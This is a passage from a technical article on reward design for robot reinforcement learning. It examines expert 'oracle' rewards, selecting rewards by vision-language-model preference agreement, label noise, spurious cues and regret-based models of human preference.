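which gives p = 0.5. A car that crashed on slightly fewer than half of its trips would earn more than one that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues applied this test to the nine driving rewards, and none of them required safer driving than they estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

With a heavier penalty, however, a car that cannot yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. A weight that misrepresents the task can therefore still be useful early in training.

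An expert reward can also stop guiding the robot partway through a task. In the humanoid package task, Lee and colleagues write that an expert reward brought the robot to the package but not through the delivery. The reward may be highest for a completed delivery but still too low for the first clumsy push. The example is somewhat uncertain, because they write in the caption to the same picture that the expert reward did lead to success, but with the wrong kind of movement. Since policies trained on the expert rewards rarely succeeded on the humanoid tasks, the robot probably stalled in most attempts. Longer training or better exploration might get it past such a point, as might a single extra reward term like the one that helped the Reward Design Agent plug in a charger.

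Finally, the expert may have tuned the reward for a different algorithm or training budget. For example, McLean and colleagues used Meta-World's V1 and V2 rewards to train MAML and RL², two algorithms that practise on many tasks to adapt quickly to new ones. MAML did about equally well with V1 and V2, but RL² did much worse with V1. The researchers think V1's enormous range disrupted RL² because RL² receives the raw reward as an input. A researcher who used only MAML would have had no reason to replace V1.

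One reward formula can have several faults, and a researcher cannot tell them apart from the success rate alone. The researcher could start by training for longer. If success rises, the reward was probably hard to learn from. If the total reward rises but success does not, the formula probably rewards the wrong behavior.

### What the expert was trying to do

Meta-World's expert rewards, whose near-perfect scores left CoRe almost nothing to surpass, worked even outside the conditions they were tuned for. Assuming Ni and colleagues used V2, its developers had tuned the rewards for PPO and 20 million steps, whereas Ni and colleagues used SAC and 500,000 steps, a fortieth as many. Starting the hand closer to the objects probably helped. Designing a reward by trial and error risks overfitting it to the conditions used for tuning, but does not always do so.

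The experts also worked under restrictions that need not apply to a reward search. V2's designers wanted 50 rewards on a similar scale, and they deliberately left out hints about how to move. Both choices suit a benchmark for comparing algorithms across many tasks. A search for one successful policy on one task can use any scale and any number of hints. If its reward works better, the search has outperformed the designers at something they were only partly trying to do.

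Ma and colleagues found that Eureka could improve even good expert rewards when it started from them. They take this to suggest that experts generally know which quantities matter, such as the distance from a fingertip to an object, but are less skilled at combining them into a formula. In their view, choosing the quantities takes mostly common sense, while combining them takes specialised knowledge of reinforcement learning.

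The Eureka experiments show that combining reward components is hard for machines too. They included L2R, an earlier method in which a language model builds a reward from ready-made components, taken from the expert rewards where possible. L2R kept up with Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but fell well behind on difficult ones. The experts' components were not enough, so the way the experts combined them probably mattered, even if Eureka could improve on it.

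### What "oracle" can mean

An expert reward is an "oracle" only in a limited sense. The name can refer to its designers' knowledge of the task, or it can mean that a known algorithm learned the task from the reward within a known number of steps, as PPO did with most of Meta-World's V2 rewards. The name does not guarantee that the reward ranks two failed attempts correctly, or that it will suit a learning algorithm its designers never tried.

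The success rate needed to match the oracle therefore varies by task. On most of Ni and colleagues' Meta-World tasks, matching it means near-perfect performance, while on the Isaac Gym cabinet task it means opening the door about once in nine attempts. Reporting only the improvement over the expert hides this difference, so papers also need to report the success rates.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the problem and another to train the agent. The first would stay fixed for every method in a comparison, while the second could change like the discount factor or any other setting of the learning algorithm. Most of the manipulation studies already come close to this by training on a dense reward and scoring with a success check. Beating the expert reward then means finding a better training setting, which should not be surprising.

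## When preference agreement selects a poor reward

Selecting a reward by preference agreement assumes the reward that best ranks recorded behaviour will also train the best policy. That assumption can fail even when the selected reward has a very high agreement score, and the failure is not visible in the score.

### Wrong labels

Ni and colleagues counted their VLM's label as correct if it preferred the clip in which the task was further along. Averaged over their tasks, the VLM labelled 51.5 per cent of video pairs correctly and 15.0 per cent wrongly, and gave no preference on 33.5 per cent. About 77 per cent of the preferences it gave were therefore correct.

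If the mistakes are random, they shrink the differences between candidates but keep them in the same order on average. Suppose each decided label is wrong with probability e, and a candidate truly orders a share a of the pairs correctly. On average it will match this share of the labels:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

When the label error rate e is 0.226, candidates that agree with 90 and 80 per cent of the true preferences match about 72 and 66 per cent of the labels. This nearly halves the better candidate's lead, so chance can reverse it more easily.

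The table shows an estimate of how often the better of these two candidates would win. It assumes that mistakes are independent, that the candidates disagree with each other on a fifth of the pairs, and that a third of the labels are undecided. CoRe has about 20 labels when it first replaces its reward on Fold Cloth. On Meta-World, it has about 120 at the first replacement and 500 when labelling ends.

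| Labels | Better candidate wins, no mistakes | Better candidate wins, CoRe's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 67% |
| 120 | 98% | 87% |
| 500 | almost always | 99% |

Choosing among four finished programs also leaves little room to fit wrong labels. A wrong label can change which program is chosen, but not what any program rewards. A neural network may fit the wrong labels along with the right ones.

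The evidence for this advantage is weak. With the same VLM, CoRe's selected code did much better than its residual network on Meta-World but worse on all three SoftGym tasks. The code also uses exact positions and starts from GPT-4.1 mini's prior knowledge of the task, while the network learns from images, so label noise is only one possible reason for the difference. A stronger VLM improved the network on Hammer, but there is no matching result for the selected code. Ni and colleagues describe the selected code as "sensitive to task difficulty and label noise", citing its limited improvement on Hammer and Fold Cloth. A direct test would be to reverse a known share of the labels and then repeat both the selection and the fitting.

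Systematic labelling errors are more dangerous than random ones because collecting more labels doesn't cancel them out. Ni and colleagues made the robot's arm transparent in the images to focus the VLM on the objects, so its labels contain almost no direct information about how the arm moves. A perfect reward would match only about 77 per cent of the decided labels, and a reward that makes the same errors as the VLM could match more of them and be selected instead.

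Giving the labeller more information can bring its preferences closer to people's. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares a VLM's choices between simulated racing drivers with those of ten people who knew the game. The VLM agreed with people 63 per cent of the time when it had only video. It agreed 74 per cent of the time when it also had the car's recorded data, close to the 79 per cent rate at which people agreed with one another. CoRe's VLM receives only images, although the simulator could also supply exact positions.

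### Behaviour outside the recordings

Even when the labels are correct, preference agreement can miss a fault that no recorded clip shows. Suppose a candidate for the sweeping task rewards every centimetre the cube moves towards the hole but has no penalty for moving it away. The reward that taught the simulated bicycle to ride in circles had the same fault. If all the recorded clips start with the cube in the same place and none shows a robot pushing it away from the hole, this candidate can agree with every label. A robot trained on it can earn more reward by pushing the cube back and forth than by sweeping it in.

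Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied this problem in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They define a learned reward's error as its average distance from the true reward over the recorded data, divided by the true reward's range. A policy's regret is the difference between its true return and the best policy's, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies' true returns.

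A sufficiently low error in the learned reward provably guarantees low regret, provided the data give every state-action pair some probability. But the error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest pair. For any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward can have that error and still lead to a very bad policy.

Suppose the state-action pairs a bad policy visits make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A learned reward that gives the maximum on those pairs and equals the true reward everywhere else has an error below ε, yet it makes the bad policy optimal. No data distribution can rule this out if there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, because at least one policy's pairs must make up a fraction ε or less of the data. For an error of 1 per cent, 100 such policies are enough.

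Preference agreement can select a poor reward, because a reward that is wrong only in states missing from the labelled clips still agrees with every correct label. On Meta-World, CoRe's 500 labelled pairs contain at most 20,000 steps, while the robot trains for 500,000 steps.

The theorem shows that low error does not guarantee a good reward, but it does not establish how often selection picks a poor one. Its harmful reward was constructed deliberately, and a language model asked to write four rewards for a sweeping task is unlikely to produce one like it. A formula based on distances also behaves predictably far from the recordings, whereas a neural network may not. Fluri and colleagues found that the problem persists when training penalises a policy for deviating from a reference policy, a common precaution with chatbots.

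New clips help, especially clips from policies trained on the candidates, because those policies are the most likely to exploit a candidate's faults. CoRe takes its clips from the robot's own practice, but on Meta-World it stops collecting labels after roughly the first fifth of training. Muslimani and colleagues recommend clips that show clearly different behaviours, and they obtained theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, agreement scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, so variety can matter more than quantity. A robot arm can behave in many more ways, so 12 trajectories would probably not be enough.

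### Cues that happen to fit the labels

A reward can also rank clips correctly for the wrong reason. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built four ManiSkill tasks in which a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. Within each task, a reward network could therefore predict every label from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours.

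The table gives the share of pairs, in per cent, that networks trained on images ranked correctly.

| Task | One task, familiar colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks together, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |
| Push | 100.0 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Place | 98.0 | 46.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Pull | 100.0 | 5.3 | 58.7 | 98.0 |

On the Pull task, the network ranked every pair of familiar clips correctly but ranked almost every pair of unfamiliar clips backwards. Its perfect score on the familiar clips did not predict this failure. Training on four tasks together partly corrected the rankings, because the larger cube was not the same colour in all four.

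The last column shows the remedy proposed by Hwang and colleagues, which adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". The network turns a clip into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the reason into a list ψ of the same length. The method splits φ into two parts, one of which points in the direction of the reason:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Training makes this part account for the preference. In the version shown in the table, training also pushes the remaining part to give both clips the same reward. In tests that used exact states instead of images, providing reasons for only a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on the colour-swapped Pick task from 54.0 to 78.3 per cent. Increasing the number of preference pairs from 200 to 2,000 per task hardly helped the methods that ignored reasons.

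On Meta-World, the misleading cue was background colour, which matched the preferred clips during training. After the colours were swapped, ordinary networks trained on one task ranked 23.3 per cent of pairs correctly for pushing and 11.3 per cent for pushing around a wall. A looser version of the method, trained on both tasks with reasons, reached 79.3 and 90.0 per cent. A computer generated the labels and reasons in all these tests, and people's reasons would be less tidy.

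Hwang and colleagues tested fitted networks, whereas selected code is partly protected from this failure. The programs in CoRe receive positions and angles, so they cannot reward a colour or a background. But a reward based on positions can also be misleading. Early in training, the cube usually moves only when the hand is touching it, so a reward for keeping the hand near the cube may agree with most labels. A robot trained on that reward alone would reach the cube and stay there.

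Simulation makes this easy to check. Researchers could add clips in which the hand rests on a stationary cube, or in which the cube slides into the hole after the hand has left it, and see whether a candidate reward still ranks them correctly. The VLM's reasons for its choices could serve a similar purpose. In the sweeping example that Ni and colleagues publish, the VLM explains its choice, but the agreement formula uses only the choice.

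### A learner that improves

A candidate reward function's agreement score on a fixed set of labels stays the same throughout training, but how well the robot learns from the function may change a great deal. This is partly because the variance of the reward depends on what the current policy is likely to do.

In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this change on the Isaac Gym cabinet task. They used three candidate rewards: a dense one meant for early learning, one closer to the task, and an alternative for later use. At several points in training, they copied the whole learner, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate, and compared the copies' performance.

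After 500 updates, none of these comparisons gave a reliable winner. After 1,000, the same candidate won every trial of 200 or 400 further updates. After 1,500, no candidate that won a trial of 100 further updates also won a trial of 400. The best reward therefore depended on the robot's skill and on the length of the trial.

They then trained policies with and without a change of reward, using eight random seeds. Training on the task-faithful reward throughout gave an average peak success score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.022. Starting with a short warm-up on the dense reward raised these to 0.389 and 0.163. The difference in peak scores could easily be chance (p = 0.305), because results varied greatly between seeds. When training on the task-faithful reward alone was also given the computing time spent on comparisons, its peak score rose to 0.339, but its final score was still only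 0.019. The warm-up's clearest benefit was therefore that the robot kept more of what it had learned.

These comparisons used short training runs and no preference labels, so they are indirect evidence about agreement. But they suggest a remedy, which is to use agreement to shortlist rewards and then test those briefly on a copy of the current learner. This requires some of the training that agreement was meant to avoid, though far less than a full run for each candidate.

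Repeatedly replacing the reward does not solve the problem by itself. Wu and colleagues also tried three simple rules for choosing a reward during training, which had average peak scores between 0.051 and 0.113, worse than never switching. CoRe performs well despite replacing its formula several times, but it also recalculates every stored reward after a change and has the residual reward to soften the effect.

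### What a preference label measures

The agreement formula adds up a candidate's rewards over each clip, on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total. But people may judge clips differently. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. The other has just escaped a crash with a scrape and has lost a little. The first car has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

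Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning here how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a clip σ is

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [total reward in σ + V*(end)]

where V* is the best return achievable from a state. A clip in which every action is optimal has a regret of zero.

The difference matters for sweeping. Suppose the reward is −1 per step until the cube is in the hole, and a perfect robot moves the cube 1 cm per step. In the earlier pair of 20-step clips, the cube sits 5 cm from the hole in A, and the robot sweeps it from 30 cm away to 20 cm in B.

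| | Total reward | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −20 | −5 | −5 | 20 |
| Clip B | −20 | −30 | −20 | 10 |

Someone who judges by regret prefers B because the robot in that clip was making progress. The two clips have equal total reward, so CoRe's formula would give this reward no credit for the pair, even though the reward describes the task well. CoRe's VLM judges each clip by how it ends, so it would choose A, which fits neither the regret model nor the total-reward model.

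Comparing clips by their total reward can also fail to reveal a reversed goal. Adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step makes it +1, without changing which of two equally long clips has the higher total. But if an episode ends when the robot succeeds, the best policy under the +1 reward is never to succeed. This does no harm on Meta-World, where episodes always last 500 steps, but it could on a task such as HumanoidBench's package delivery, which ends at success.

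To find out how people judge, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van in a grid world. The participants first learned what each event was worth in dollars. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the participants' choices, using a loss that is 0.69 for a coin toss and lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, which means the models typically gave probabilities of 54 and 57 per cent to the choices people made. Regret was the better model but still left most of the variation unexplained.

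Learning rewards from these preferences with the regret model also produced better policies, especially when there were few labels. With enough labels, both models led to nearly optimal policies. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than random behaviour.

Scoring candidates by regret would take a lot of computation for a robot arm, because calculating V* requires solving the task under each candidate. Selecting by preference agreement was meant to avoid that training. Comparing complete episodes that start from the same state would take less computation. If outcomes are deterministic and both episodes reach a terminal state, regret and total reward give the same ranking. For labels like CoRe's, scoring each candidate by its reward at the last step of a clip, rather than its total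 reward over the clip, would match the VLM's instructions more closely.

### Does higher agreement pick the better reward?

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, is one way to answer this. It is computed for a reward and its discount factor together, because discounting can change which trajectory has the higher return. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) keeps this definition.

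Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. The four possibilities make six pairs, and the reward and the person agree on five, which gives

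(5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

The coefficient weights all six pairs equally, but they may not affect learning equally. If the learner can do no better than the driver who crashes one time in ten, the one wrongly ranked pair determines whether it learns to drive or to stay parked.

The 11 practitioners in their grid-world study chose between two rewards at a time. They had a ranking of 12 trajectories and videos to represent an expert's preferences. The researchers determined which reward in each pair was better by training agents on every reward with three algorithms.

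| What the practitioners saw | Better reward chosen | Workload, 1 to 7 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| Rewards and coefficients | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| Rewards, coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Without the coefficient, 55 per cent of participants did no better than guessing. Three others chose perfectly without it, so it mainly helped people who could not predict a reward's effects from its formula.

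The study shows that agreement can be a very good guide when the labels are right and the trajectories are varied, but it does not test other conditions. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own success metric, the number of steps without hunger, so the labels had none of the mistakes a VLM makes. The researchers also used this metric to decide which reward was better, so the labels matched the final test exactly.

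Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran a harder test with rewards for Gran Turismo. They used 400 VLM preferences between trained drivers to measure how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred driver. The coefficient was clearly better than guessing only when they calculated it from about 100 preferences or more. New rewards may need more, because the preferences used to calculate the coefficient came from the same 400 used for the test. A driver trained on a reward tends to score well under it, so a preference for that driver also raises the reward's coefficient.

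Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used the coefficient in their own system to filter ten candidate rewards down to five, with at most 30 preferences each time. The system then trained a driver on each remaining reward, and the VLM chose among the drivers by how they raced. Three of the system's ten searches produced a driver that beat GT Sophy, a champion-level driver trained on an expert reward, but the researchers acknowledge that the filter probably contributed little.
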